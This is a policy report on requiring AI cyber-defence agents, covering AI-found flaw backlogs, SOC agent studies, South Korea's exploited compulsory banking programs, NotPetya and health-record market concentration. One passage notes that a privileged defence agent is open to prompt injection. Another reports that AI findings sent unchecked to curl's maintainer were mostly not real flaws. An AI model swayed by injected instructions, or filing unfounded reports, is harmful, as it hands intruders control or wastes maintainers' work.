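Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger behind the dashboard (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September.

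Anthropic's dashboard shows a higher total of 629 flaws patched, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the gap to different counting methods. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of repair, and VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has some interest in a pessimistic reading. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, preserves the dashboard's figures from May, so readers can see the trend.

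| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched a larger share of the flaws in November than in May, but the backlog tripled. Over those 23 weeks, the reported total grew by about 150 a week and the patched total by about 23. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates from its totals in November, so the true flow of reports was higher.

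Some reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, looked into 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no security flaw. Another six were real but of low severity. The 94.2% figure doesn't capture this, because it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

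A requirement for operators doesn't shorten this queue. A hospital can't install a patch that nobody has written, however good its agent is, and a shorter deadline won't make a volunteer write one sooner. Until a patch exists, the agent is mainly useful for containment.

### Agents in working SOCs

Containing an intruder requires different skills from repairing code. The agent has to judge from logs whether an alert is a real attack, and then decide what to shut down, often with little time. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on the first step in the laboratory, using alerts from two sets of recorded network traffic. GPT-5 judged 98% of the alerts correctly on one set and 34 of 35 (97.1%) on the other, but its one error on the second set was to miss one of only five real attacks. For a hospital, missing that attack would matter more than correctly dismissing the 30 false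 alarms.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests agents under conditions closer to an analyst's real work. Each agent starts from a single alert and has to search a running log system for evidence, although the attacks in the logs are recordings. In October 2026, the paper still described reliable first-line triage by such agents as "largely underexplored".

Researchers have also studied working SOCs, mostly to see how people use AI as an assistant. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts in one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. They most often asked what a command meant (31% of queries). For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked as analysts in a SOC while they built an AI assistant and observed how their colleagues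 used it. The paper also cites an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts wrote with the AI could save effort and read better.

Vendors report much larger gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. In an earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices, those who had an AI assistant worked 26% faster than those who didn't. These results deserve some weight because random assignment is a good way to show that a tool caused a difference. But Microsoft was testing its own products, and according to the survey, the earlier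 trial was neither blinded nor independently repeated.

More importantly, none of these studies measured whether letting an agent isolate machines or install patches by itself leads to fewer or less serious breaches. The water utility's decision depended on that effect, an assumed fall from 10% to 4%. CSIS, which wants wide adoption, acknowledges that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings.

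### Evidence that rules change behaviour

Even a good tool helps only if a rule leads operators to use it well. Anderson and Moore give an example from banking. American banks had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally avoided refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

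The two countries differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that liability caused the gap. It does show that high spending and poor security can go together, which means that a rule that measures compliance by purchases may not improve security. The American rule made banks pay for fraud and let them choose their defences, much as an outcome requirement would.

Publicity can also push companies to repair flaws. Anderson and Moore cite research by Ashish Arora and colleagues, who found that software companies issued fixes faster when flaws became public. The research covered many flaws, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison of two countries, though flaws that become public may differ from those that stay secret. Publicity can also do harm in the short run. The number of attacks rose after disclosure, since attackers read the same announcements, even as the number of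 reported flaws fell over time.

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws offers a more direct test of deadlines, because federal agencies have to repair the listed flaws by a set date and private companies generally don't have to. Comparing how quickly agencies and companies repair the same flaws in the same weeks would reveal more than comparing listed flaws with unlisted ones, because CISA lists a flaw only once attackers are using it, and a sensible operator would then hurry with or without a rule. Agencies and companies may also differ in staff and budget, so the most convincing sign of an effect would be a gap in repair speed that opened between them after the deadlines began.

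Without a deadline, repair is probably slow. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to findings by the ratings agency Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. If so, listing a flaw publicly has not been enough to make most organisations act quickly, and a deadline could speed up repair considerably. Researchers can measure the effect of the three-day limit in BOD 26-04 from the date it took effect. They would need to count failed patches and outages as well as days, because an agency can meet a deadline by installing a bad patch.

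### Require, pay or cooperate

CSIS wants a law that would require or reward AI defences and also cover finding and patching flaws. It also wants public money for sectors with fewer resources. It urges haste mainly because other countries are catching up. Most assessments it cites suggest that China already has comparable models or will have them in a little under a year. On that view, waiting for years of careful trials would leave operators exposed when they are most at risk.

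Others want government to work with companies without compelling them. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), Kertai and Castro (2026) agree that operators need to adopt AI defences faster. They propose that agencies and AI companies test models together against realistic attacks, share intelligence on new threats and keep security standards up to date. They also ask Congress for a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits to pay for finding and fixing flaws in critical or widely used systems.

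A voluntary system can reach many companies, but it also depends on Congress renewing the legal protections that make them willing to take part. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, concerns a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they voluntarily share information about threats. Congress let the law lapse for more than six weeks in autumn 2025 and then extended it only for short periods. One legislative staffer estimated that without the law, information sharing might fall by 80 to 90%.

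CSIS and ITIF disagree mainly about whether operators need to be forced or only helped, and the water utility's figures show how much help would be enough. The agent is worth $60,000 a year to the utility and costs $200,000. If a credit matched the utility's spending dollar for dollar, the utility would still have to pay $100,000, so it would refuse. A grant would have to cover at least $140,000, or 70% of the price, for the purchase to make sense. At that rate, $500 million would subsidise about 3,600 such agents for one year.

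A requirement costs the government less than a subsidy, because the utility or its customers pay. It also reaches operators that would refuse a grant, which matters most where one badly defended operator exposes the rest. But under a subsidy, unlike a product requirement, a utility can switch off an agent that performs badly without breaking the law. This is a clear advantage when there is so little evidence on how agents perform in real networks.

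## When compulsory software became the way in

Since 2006, first the law and then the banks have required South Korean bank customers to install programs meant to protect their accounts from thieves, leaving them little freedom to switch off a bad one. North Korean hackers have repeatedly used flaws in these programs to break into South Korean companies. The programs are much simpler than defence agents, but the attacks show what can happen when almost everyone has to run the same few security products.

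### How the programs became compulsory

In the 1990s web browsers lacked the security features that online banking needed, so South Korean banks supplied their own through browser add-ons. The government developed a national encryption method and required banks to use it. From 2002, customers also needed an accredited certificate, a digital file proving their identity, to bank or shop online. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) traces the security programs back to these certificates. A web page could not normally read a file on the customer's disk, so reading the certificate required extra software.

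In 2005 thieves stole 50 million won, then about $50,000, from customers of Korea Exchange Bank after taking remote control of their computers. The security researcher Wladimir Palant (2023) found two news reports from the time. The victims had done nothing wrong, and the press blamed the bank for not requiring a security program it offered that could have stopped the attack. The bank promised to make such a program compulsory. The next year the government amended its rules on electronic finance to require security programs, including ones that block intruders and stop keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types.

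That product requirement lasted until 2015. By then foreigners were complaining that they couldn't get the certificates, and Microsoft was abandoning ActiveX, the technology behind the add-ons. The government stopped requiring the certificates and the security programs, but almost all financial companies kept requiring the programs as their own policy. When Yun and colleagues checked the country's 17 top-tier banks, 11 refused to let customers log in without the programs. Another two told customers that installation was required but let them in anyway.

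No law has required the current programs for about a decade, although Yun and colleagues call them "mandated". The repeal changed little because banks had built their websites around the programs and changing the sites would have been expensive.

### Getting around the browser

A browser treats every web page as a possible threat and runs it in a sandbox, a closed area from which the page can't read files, watch the keyboard or control other programs. The Korean programs need to do those things. Different programs manage certificates, act as firewalls, protect the keyboard, or collect details about the computer so that the bank can spot unusual transactions.

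The current generation gets around the sandbox by running a small web server on the customer's own computer. When the customer opens the bank's site, a script on the page tries to contact that server. If the server doesn't respond, the page sends the customer to an installation screen. The program runs outside the sandbox, so once it is running, the page can use it to read a file or intercept keystrokes.

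The program starts with the computer and waits for requests all day, even when the customer is not banking. Any website can try to contact it. The customer's safety depends on how well the program checks which site sent a request, and several of the programs did this badly or not at all.

### A keyboard guard that could record keys

Palant examined TouchEn nxKey, a keyboard protection program whose browser extension alone had more than 10 million users. It is meant to work like this:

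1. The customer clicks on the password box, and the bank's page notifies the program.
2. The program intercepts each keystroke before Windows passes it on.
3. It encrypts the keystrokes and hands them to the page, which shows dummy text in the box.
4. The bank's server decrypts the password.

A keylogger on the computer should therefore see only scrambled text. But the program accepted whatever identity a website gave it. A malicious page could pose as a bank, request keystrokes and receive whatever the person typed, unencrypted, even in another program. However, Palant notes that the stolen keystrokes never reached their intended destination, so someone typing a password would see nothing appear and might become suspicious.

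He reported seven flaws in the product. It also had no automatic updates and contained a seven-year-old encryption library that was 18 releases behind.

Better code would not have made the protection programs reliable against keyloggers, because a keylogger usually needs deep access to the computer, and an intruder with that access can normally interfere with the browser or the protection program too. Palant argues that banks should instead ask customers to confirm each transaction on a second device that shows the amount and recipient, as banks in Europe generally do.

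### Nineteen flaws in seven programs

Yun and colleagues studied seven programs that top-tier banks required and found 19 flaws. They tested the programs from the outside, reverse-engineered the code, and fed some of the programs large numbers of malformed inputs to see what broke. At a government agency's request, they identify the products only by letter.

Attackers could turn two of the keyboard protection programs into keyloggers. In another, the researchers combined two flaws so that an attacker could run software on someone's computer just by getting them to visit a malicious page. Other flaws let a website crash the protection or turn it off.

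The most lasting damage came from another kind of certificate, the root certificate. A computer's list of root certificates determines which issuers it trusts to confirm that a website is genuine. All seven programs added their own certificate to that list. One supplier had hidden the matching secret key inside its program, where the researchers found it and used it to forge a certificate for google.com. Any computer that had ever had the program installed would accept the forgery, because uninstalling the program didn't remove its root certificate. Five of the seven programs left their root certificates behind when uninstalled.

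The suppliers' repairs were uneven. In one case, the researchers had demonstrated an attack from a test address on their own computer. The supplier blocked only that address, so the same attack was still possible from any other, although the researchers had already explained how to make a list of permitted sites. The supplier fixed the flaw properly only after the researchers reported it again.

Even a willing supplier had trouble delivering a patch. Customers download the programs from their bank rather than the supplier, and some repairs also require the bank to change its website, but banks were reluctant to change systems that worked. Nine institutions were distributing versions of one program with release dates from February 2019 to August 2023, so a customer who followed the instructions could still install software that was years out of date. By the time the paper appeared, suppliers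 had patched the flaws they could fix immediately, but for several of the design problems they had only restricted access.

### What customers had on their computers

Yun and colleagues surveyed 400 people, matched by age and sex to South Korean internet users, to find out how widely the programs had spread. Of the 378 who banked online, 368 (97%) had installed at least one of the programs, and the other ten weren't sure. About 59% of all respondents said they didn't understand what the programs did, and only 15% knew that the programs ran all the time. Most thought the programs ran only during a visit to the bank's website.

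Just over half of respondents said they would not have used the programs if given a choice. The researchers give this figure little weight because asking about compulsion may have suggested the idea. Still, 44% called the programs somewhat or very helpful.

People often forget what they have installed, so the researchers also inspected the computers of 48 volunteers. They found an average of nine such programs on each, four of them among the seven that the study had analysed. One computer had 24, and two had none. On 27 of the computers, at least one of these programs dated from 2022 or earlier.

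This sample is much weaker than the survey. The volunteers came through a university notice board and social networks, and 44 of them were in their twenties. They had also agreed to install an inspection tool, so the sample may favour people who are good with computers. The true national average could be higher or lower than nine, but the survey leaves little doubt that the programs are nearly universal.

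### How North Korea used them

In April 2021 Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, broke into Initech, the maker of a banking security program called INISAFE CrossWeb EX. Lazarus spent about a year preparing to exploit the program's flaws, then planted malicious code on the websites of South Korean news outlets. Visiting an infected page was enough to install malware on a computer that had a flawed version of INISAFE. Security researchers call this a watering-hole attack, because the attacker waits where the victims will come.

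Police found 207 hacked computers at 61 organisations, including biomedical and defence companies, according to Daum News' *NK's Lazarus Group hacked 61 S. Korean media, organizations* (2023). Police said the software was installed on more than 10 million computers, a figure that Yun and colleagues give as the number compromised. Police believed that Lazarus had planned to take over many more machines for a mass attack, which the authorities blocked. By mid-April 2023 about 80% of computers had the repaired version, which would leave some two million without it.

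A second campaign exploited MagicLine4NX, a program for logging in with certificates, and infected computers at more than 50 public institutions and companies. The maker had released a patch in March 2023, but Asia Business Daily's *Famous Domestic 'Gongdong Injeungseo Login' Program Breached* reported that few people had installed it three months later. An official of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) said the program keeps starting by itself until the user updates or deletes it. Someone who had last used it years earlier could still be open to attack.

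In one of these attacks, the hackers used MagicLine to enter a computer connected to the internet, then reached the victim's separate internal network through a flaw in the system that linked the network to that computer. According to NIS and NCSC's *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), a joint advisory from South Korea and Britain, a security policy on the linking system stopped the malware from reporting back to the hackers, who could otherwise have taken a large amount of internal data.

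Prompt patching would not have stopped every attack. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Lazarus broke into at least six South Korean companies in finance, telecommunications, chipmaking and other industries. *Operation SyncHole*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, concludes that the attackers most likely got in through Cross EX, a program that lets banking software work with different browsers. The infected computers had the newest version of Cross EX. Lazarus was exploiting another Korean program, AnySign4PC, in March 2026, according to AhnLab's *March 2026 Security Issues in the Korean & Global Financial Sector*. AhnLab makes similar banking security software, so it has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of such programs.

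### What South Korea has changed

In 2020 the government abolished the special legal status of the accredited certificate so that private certificates could compete with it. More recent measures address the programs themselves. The Financial Security Institute now pays people who report flaws in software that financial firms use or give to customers (Asia Business Daily, *Financial Security Institute Launches 2026 Financial Sector Software Vulnerability Reporting Reward Program*, 2026).

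In autumn 2025 the National Security Office went further and said it planned to restrict the software that financial and public institutions force consumers to install, Asia Business Daily reported. A plan that several ministries announced that October would also make it easier for consumers to prove their case when a company's negligence leads to a hack, according to Asia Business Daily's *Security Inspections for 1,600 IT Systems*. The second change may matter more than it seems, because banks that expect to pay for fraud have a reason to care whether the software works.

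South Korea is also reconsidering an older duty on the financial firms themselves, which since 2013 have had to keep their internal networks separate from outside networks. Park (2026) reports in *Fighting AI with AI* that the authorities announced on 5 November 2026 that they would replace this rule in phases with an AI-based security framework. A task force is to draft the plan by the end of March 2027, and firms that manage cyber risk well may move first. The authorities had already granted temporary exemptions in June so that firms could use AI security tools. Experts warned that loosening the rule before other safeguards were ready could create new weaknesses. The MagicLine attack gives some support to both sides, since the hackers crossed between the two networks but the barrier then kept them from getting data out.

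### Tax software in Ukraine and China

The North Korean hackers mostly chose their victims and stole information. *Lazarus Group's Undercover Operations*, a talk by Lee, Lee and Kim on the South Korean response team's investigation, described a worse case, in which the attackers infect every visitor and destroy their systems. Ukraine had already suffered something similar in 2017.

Companies in Ukraine had to file tax documents electronically, and around 80% of them used a program called M.E.Doc. Hackers broke into the maker's network and added a backdoor to at least three of the program's updates in spring 2017. The security company ESET found that the backdoor collected each company's official identification number, so the hackers could tell whose computer they had reached. On 27 June they used the backdoor to release NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently.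 NotPetya then spread by itself between computers inside each network.

The journalist Andy Greenberg later reported that NotPetya hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies, two airports and more than 22 banks. It also reached foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa, according to Greenberg, and lost up to $300 million. American officials put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion and blamed Russian military intelligence.

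In June 2020, the American security company Trustwave described GoldenSpy, a hidden program installed by Chinese tax software. A Trustwave client had opened an office in China, and its local bank told it to install a program called Intelligent Tax to pay local taxes. The software worked for paying taxes, but about two hours after installation it also secretly downloaded GoldenSpy, which gave outsiders complete control of the computer. Uninstalling the tax software left GoldenSpy in place. A few days after Trustwave published its findings, the tax software began delivering a tool that deleted GoldenSpy and its traces. Trustwave couldn't establish who had ordered the hidden program or how many companies had it, so the case shows that compulsory software can conceal such a program, but not how often this happens.

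China had tried a more open form of compulsion in May 2009, when the government told computer makers to supply a web filter called Green Dam with every new personal computer sold from 1 July. After about a day of testing, researchers at the University of Michigan found that any website a user visited could take control of a computer running the filter. The government postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect and later limited it to places such as schools and internet cafés. Yun and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to the security flaws, but anger about censorship and objections from computer makers and foreign governments probably mattered at least as much.

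The word "compulsory" covers a different arrangement in each case.

| Software | What was compulsory | Who applied the pressure | Could people do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean banking programs, 2006–2015 | Certain kinds of security program | The government, through the banks | Not for online banking on a computer |
| Korean banking programs since 2015 | The programs each bank chose | The banks | Yes, at six of the 17 top-tier banks |
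| M.E.Doc | Electronic tax filing, by any suitable program | The tax authorities; the market favoured M.E.Doc | Yes, by changing to a rival program |
| Intelligent Tax (GoldenSpy) | This one program, for the client Trustwave studied | A local bank | Only by defying the bank |
| Green Dam | Supplying the filter with new computers | The government | Yes, buyers could remove it |

The law required a particular product in only the first and last of these cases. The most destructive attack came through a program that the law didn't require. Ukraine's rule specified a task and let companies choose the software, and most chose the same program.

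### Why compulsion can make software worse

The first reason is that attackers know where to find the software. Suppose a hacker discovers a flaw in a security program and wants to get into 60 particular companies, each through one employee's computer. If a fifth of computers run the program, the hacker can get into about 12 of the companies, but if nearly every computer runs it, the same work gives access to nearly all 60. Asia Business Daily's *KAIST* reports that the team behind the South Korean study named compulsory installation as one of the main reasons North Korea targets these programs.

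The second reason concerns the supplier's incentives. Customers normally stop paying for a product they find useless or dangerous, but Palant points out that banks pay for the Korean programs, not the people who run them. The banks may mainly want protection from blame. If a customer loses money, the bank can reply that it made the customer install all the right software. The supplier therefore has good reason to add features that banks will notice, but little reason to replace an old encryption library. Users gave the TouchEn extension an average of 1.3 stars out of five, but the rating hardly mattered because they still had to install it and give it access to their computers.

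Similar neglect occurred in Ukraine. After NotPetya, the head of the country's cyber police said security companies had repeatedly warned M.E.Doc's maker about its weak defences. Customers could switch to other accounting software, but switching is a nuisance, and few would have known about the warnings.

Finally, people can't protect themselves by removing the product. A South Korean who deleted MagicLine after the warning in June 2023 might have to reinstall it at the next login. Others had deleted programs but still had the root certificates. In the survey, only about one person in ten used a removal method that could clear everything.

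### Whether optional software does better

The South Korean study can't show how much of this harm came from compulsion, because the researchers tested only compulsory programs. Bad design and old code could explain many of the 19 flaws, and other researchers have found serious flaws in antivirus products that people chose freely. A fair test would compare the number of flaws and the repair times in required and optional security programs of similar age, size and access.

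Attackers also target software that no law requires, because any program with many users and deep access is worth attacking. In March 2023, the month of the MagicLine attack, the security companies SentinelOne and Sophos reported malicious code in the desktop program of 3CX, a company that sells business telephone systems. NIS and NCSC attributed the 3CX attack to North Korean hackers in their advisory that November. In 2021, criminals used Kaseya VSA, a tool for managing computers remotely, to spread ransomware to large numbers of businesses. PaperCut, the print program that AI agents attacked in 2026, was also optional.

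At 3CX, however, EDR products quickly detected the malicious update, which limited the harm, and the company advised its customers to uninstall the program. They could do so at once and make calls some other way, which is an advantage of optional software. The quick detection is also evidence for the value of security software such as EDR, which New York now requires larger financial companies to use.

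Web browsers show that widely used software doesn't have to be insecure. Almost every computer has one, and attackers study them constantly, yet they have become much safer since 2005. Their makers patch them automatically and compete for users who can switch in a few minutes. Browser makers are also among the richest companies in the world, so competition isn't the only reason for the improvement.

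The best evidence on the role of law is probably the Korean government's repeal of the legal duty in 2015. Over the following decade the programs neither improved nor disappeared, which suggests that the duty was not the only thing keeping them bad. The separation between the banks that chose the programs and the customers who had to run them seems to have mattered more than the regulation, although the regulation had created that separation.

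### Bank customers and professional operators

A hospital that must install a defence agent is in a better position than a South Korean bank customer. It chooses the supplier, signs the contract and suffers directly when the product fails, so it has a reason to complain and to switch. It can keep a list of what it has installed, and the agent's maker can patch the hospital's computers directly without first persuading a dozen banks to change their websites. Outdated versions caused much of the trouble in South Korea, and central updates would have prevented a good part of it.

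They would not have prevented NotPetya, which arrived as an update. Maersk had professional IT staff, and M.E.Doc's customers were companies, not households. Central updating delivers a poisoned or faulty file as quickly as a repair, as the failure of CrowdStrike's security software showed in 2024. Most of the organisations that Lazarus entered through banking programs were also professional operators, whose employees had installed those programs on computers connected to the company's network.

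A defence agent would also give an intruder more access than the Korean programs did. Cross EX normally runs with an ordinary user's rights, and the hackers apparently had to gain further rights after breaking in. A defence agent already has the right to stop machines and change accounts across the organisation. It is open to prompt injection, although it doesn't accept commands from every web page.

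Small operators may behave much like the bank customers. A water utility with no security staff can't judge an agent's quality. If a regulator or insurer accepts the purchase as proof of diligence, the utility has little reason to ask whether the agent works. Like the South Korean banks, it would be buying protection from blame. It would also bear only a small share of the losses from a breach, so the losses would give it only a weak reason to care.

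Singapore's rule is the closest of those now in force to the South Korean pattern, because it names a single tool. The incentives differ, since the Ministry of Defence, which built the tool, has no sales to protect and would share the embarrassment of a breach. But operators would have no alternative if the tool proved flawed, whereas a New York bank could switch to another EDR product or to equivalent controls.

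## How requirements concentrate suppliers

Singapore's rule leaves operators no choice of supplier. Under most other rules they can choose, but the market can still end up with very few suppliers. Ukraine's law did not name a tax program, yet about 80% of companies used the same one. A successful supplier of defence agents would hold privileged access to all its customers at once, so a rule's effect on the number of suppliers matters.

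### How a rule narrows the market

Suppose a regulator accepts only defence agents that have passed a test, and the test costs the supplier $500,000. A supplier with 1,000 customers can recover the cost by charging each of them $500, while a supplier with 20 customers has to charge each of them $25,000. AI products change often, so if every major update needs a new test, suppliers have to pay for testing several times a year.

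An approved list is stricter, since a supplier that isn't on it can't sell at all. Such lists already exist in finance, where SEBI's circular refers to the exchanges' "empaneled" (approved) vendors. American health software had something similar before 2009. Kibbe and Klepper wrote in *Unfreezing the health IT market* that the only certifying body had approved fewer than 40 record systems, and argued that the complicated and expensive entry rules protected established companies.

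Deadlines favour suppliers that are ready. If every hospital has to install an agent by the same date, most will buy from companies that already have a finished product and trained installers. A start-up that releases a better product a year later will find that most hospitals have just signed long contracts.

Buyers also copy each other. A security officer who picks a product that an auditor accepted at a nearby hospital can easily defend the choice if something goes wrong. Rules that require the officer to approve any alternative in writing, as New York's EDR rule does, add to the pressure to copy.

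Switching costs then keep customers where they are. Leaving its record system can cost a large American hospital group from hundreds of millions of dollars to over $1 billion (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026, *A problem of Epic proportion*). A defence agent should be much cheaper to replace because it doesn't hold the patient records, but staff would still have to learn the new product, reconnect it to their other systems and decide again what it may do without approval.

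The regulator sets the product test, the approved list and the deadline, so it can relax or drop them. A requirement that specifies outcomes needs neither a test nor a list, and a reasonable deadline gives newer suppliers time to compete. Switching costs and copying are harder to avoid because they also occur in markets without any rule.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, while ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers more weight, so one company with 40% of the market adds four times as much to the index as four companies with 10% each.

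In 2013, a market concentration score between 1,500 and 2,500 counted as moderate and anything higher counted as high (Gold, Hossain and colleagues, *Evolving Vendor Market for HITECH-Certified Ambulatory EHR Products*, 2013). American competition authorities lowered the threshold for high concentration to 1,800 in 2023.

Suppose four companies each sell defence agents to a quarter of a country's hospitals. The index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If three of the four agents run on the same AI model and the fourth runs on another developer's model, one developer has 75% of the market and the other has 25%. Counted this way, the index is 75² + 25², or 6,250. A hospital that bought two brands of agent for safety could easily find that both run on the same model.

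The index depends on which layers of software and which groups of customers are counted. A supplier with 2% of a national market may serve nearly every small water utility in it. The index also does not measure how likely a supplier is to fail. One careful supplier may be safer than ten careless ones, although its failures would reach more people.

### Health records after 2009

The best-measured example of a government pushing an entire sector to buy software is the US HITECH Act of 2009. It paid hospitals and doctors to use certified electronic health records, provided they showed "meaningful use", a set of tasks that became more demanding in stages. From 2015, hospitals that didn't adopt a system faced penalties, though they could still legally keep paper records.

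The share of US hospitals with electronic records rose from 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018, according to *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026), a US government series. By 2024 it was above 99%.

The starting figure of 9% makes the change look larger than it was. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020) re-examined the original survey in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*. A hospital counted towards the 9% only if it had all ten components of a "basic" system, so a hospital with nine was counted the same as one with none. The median hospital already had six, and 73% of hospitals reported having at least partly introduced electronic records.

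A better estimate of the payments' effect comes from Julia Adler-Milstein and a Harvard colleague, who used hospitals outside the scheme as a control group. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that annual growth in the adoption of electronic records rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among ineligible ones. Growth therefore increased by 11 points in the first group and 3.2 in the second, which leaves about 7.8 points a year that the incentives can explain.

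That estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. They were different kinds of hospital, so the assumption may be somewhat wrong, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Adler-Milstein acknowledged in Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* that critics thought hospitals might have bought the systems anyway. Everson and colleagues put the payments to hospitals at $21.8 billion, an average of $3.3 million for each one that took part.

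### More suppliers, then fewer

The law at first brought in new suppliers. *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* (2014) used data from Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies. The number of software suppliers certified on the network rose from 96 in early 2009 to 229 in early 2012. Over the same period, the concentration index, based on the number of doctors using each product, fell from 1,022 to 876. Three of the paper's five authors worked for Surescripts and the other two for the federal health department, which ran the incentive programme. But Gold and colleagues also found many suppliers in the government's payment records, which showed that doctors who claimed the incentive money used products from 353 suppliers.

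Of the 353 suppliers, 271 had fewer than 100 users among the doctors in the records, while 16 had 75% of the market. Suppliers told Gold and colleagues that the first stage of requirements had been fairly easy to meet, and they agreed that tougher stages might force some companies out.

The second stage took effect in 2014. Micky Tripathi, who ran a non-profit that helped doctors adopt electronic records, had predicted in *3 Observations About the EHR Market in 2013 and Beyond* (Becker's Hospital Review) that many smaller suppliers would lack the technology or resources to meet its requirements. HealthTechZone (2014) reported that the number of certified systems dropped from about 3,800 in the first stage to about 1,600 in the second, and that doctors were moving to larger suppliers. The figures count systems, and one company can certify several, so the number of companies may have fallen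 by less. Still, the drop is consistent with rising certification costs driving small suppliers out.

Hospitals had always had fewer suppliers to choose from than doctors' offices. *Changes to the electronic health records market* (Vest, Yoon and Bossak, 2013) studied 3,447 hospitals between 2006 and 2010 and found that competition grew for small hospitals but hardly changed for large ones. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that the hospital market's concentration index then rose from 1,452 in 2012 to over 2,500 by 2018. Over roughly the same years, the share of hospital beds covered by one supplier, Epic Systems, grew from 20.6% to 46.5%.

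KLAS, a company that researches health software, estimated suppliers' market shares as of the end of 2024, and HIT Consultant (2025) published the estimates. The table lists the square of each share to show how much each supplier adds to the concentration.

| Supplier | Share of hospitals | Squared | Share of beds | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 42.3% | 1,789 | 54.9% | 3,014 |
| Oracle Health (formerly Cerner) | 22.9% | 524 | 22.1% | 488 |
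| MEDITECH | 14.8% | 219 | 12.7% | 161 |
| TruBridge | 7.6% | 58 | 2.4% | 6 |
| Altera | 3.0% | 9 | 3.0% | 9 |
| MEDHOST and Azalea | 2.7% | 5 | 1.3% | 1 |
| All others | 6.7% | at most 45 | 3.8% | at most 14 |
| Index | 100% | about 2,600 | 100% | about 3,700 |

The index is higher by beds because Epic's customers tend to be large hospitals. Epic has since grown, reaching 43.7% of hospitals and 56.9% of beds in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Only two groups with more than ten hospitals chose a new system for all their hospitals that year, and TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* reports that both chose Epic.

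### How much of this the policy caused

The evidence that HITECH increased adoption is much better than the evidence that it concentrated the market. Adler-Milstein could compare hospitals inside and outside the scheme, but both groups bought from the same national market, so there was no market unaffected by the law to compare it with. Mandeville, Rahman and Gardner found in *Consolidation in the Electronic Health Record Market, 2009-2017* (2020) that Rhode Island's market also became more concentrated overall, but the same law applied there.

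The timing suggests that the requirements had some effect. In August 2013 KLAS Research's *Clinical Market Share 2013* described HITECH as having "drastically changed" the hospital market. Established suppliers such as GE Healthcare had effectively dropped out, and Cerner and Epic had won most new contracts since the incentives began. This was before the second stage took effect, so its tougher certification can't be the whole explanation. Abulibdeh and colleagues point to the urgent timetable, which favoured suppliers that already had the staff and experience to install large systems.

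Other causes had nothing to do with the law. Writing this software costs roughly the same for ten hospitals as for a thousand, so a large supplier can spread the cost over more customers. Epic had also proved itself years earlier on a $1.8 billion contract, awarded in 2003 by Kaiser Permanente, which cared for 8.4 million patients. Hospitals were merging too, and a merged group usually wants one system. By 2024, one or two hospital groups controlled all inpatient hospital care in nearly half of American metropolitan areas (Godwin, Levinson and Neuman, 2026, *One or Two Health Systems Controlled the Entire Market*).

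Finally, a record system becomes more useful to a hospital as its neighbours adopt the same one. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite research in which hospitals that shared a supplier were more than five times as likely to exchange patient data. They want much stronger regulation of Epic, but they accept that it has satisfied customers and that no law required anyone to choose it.

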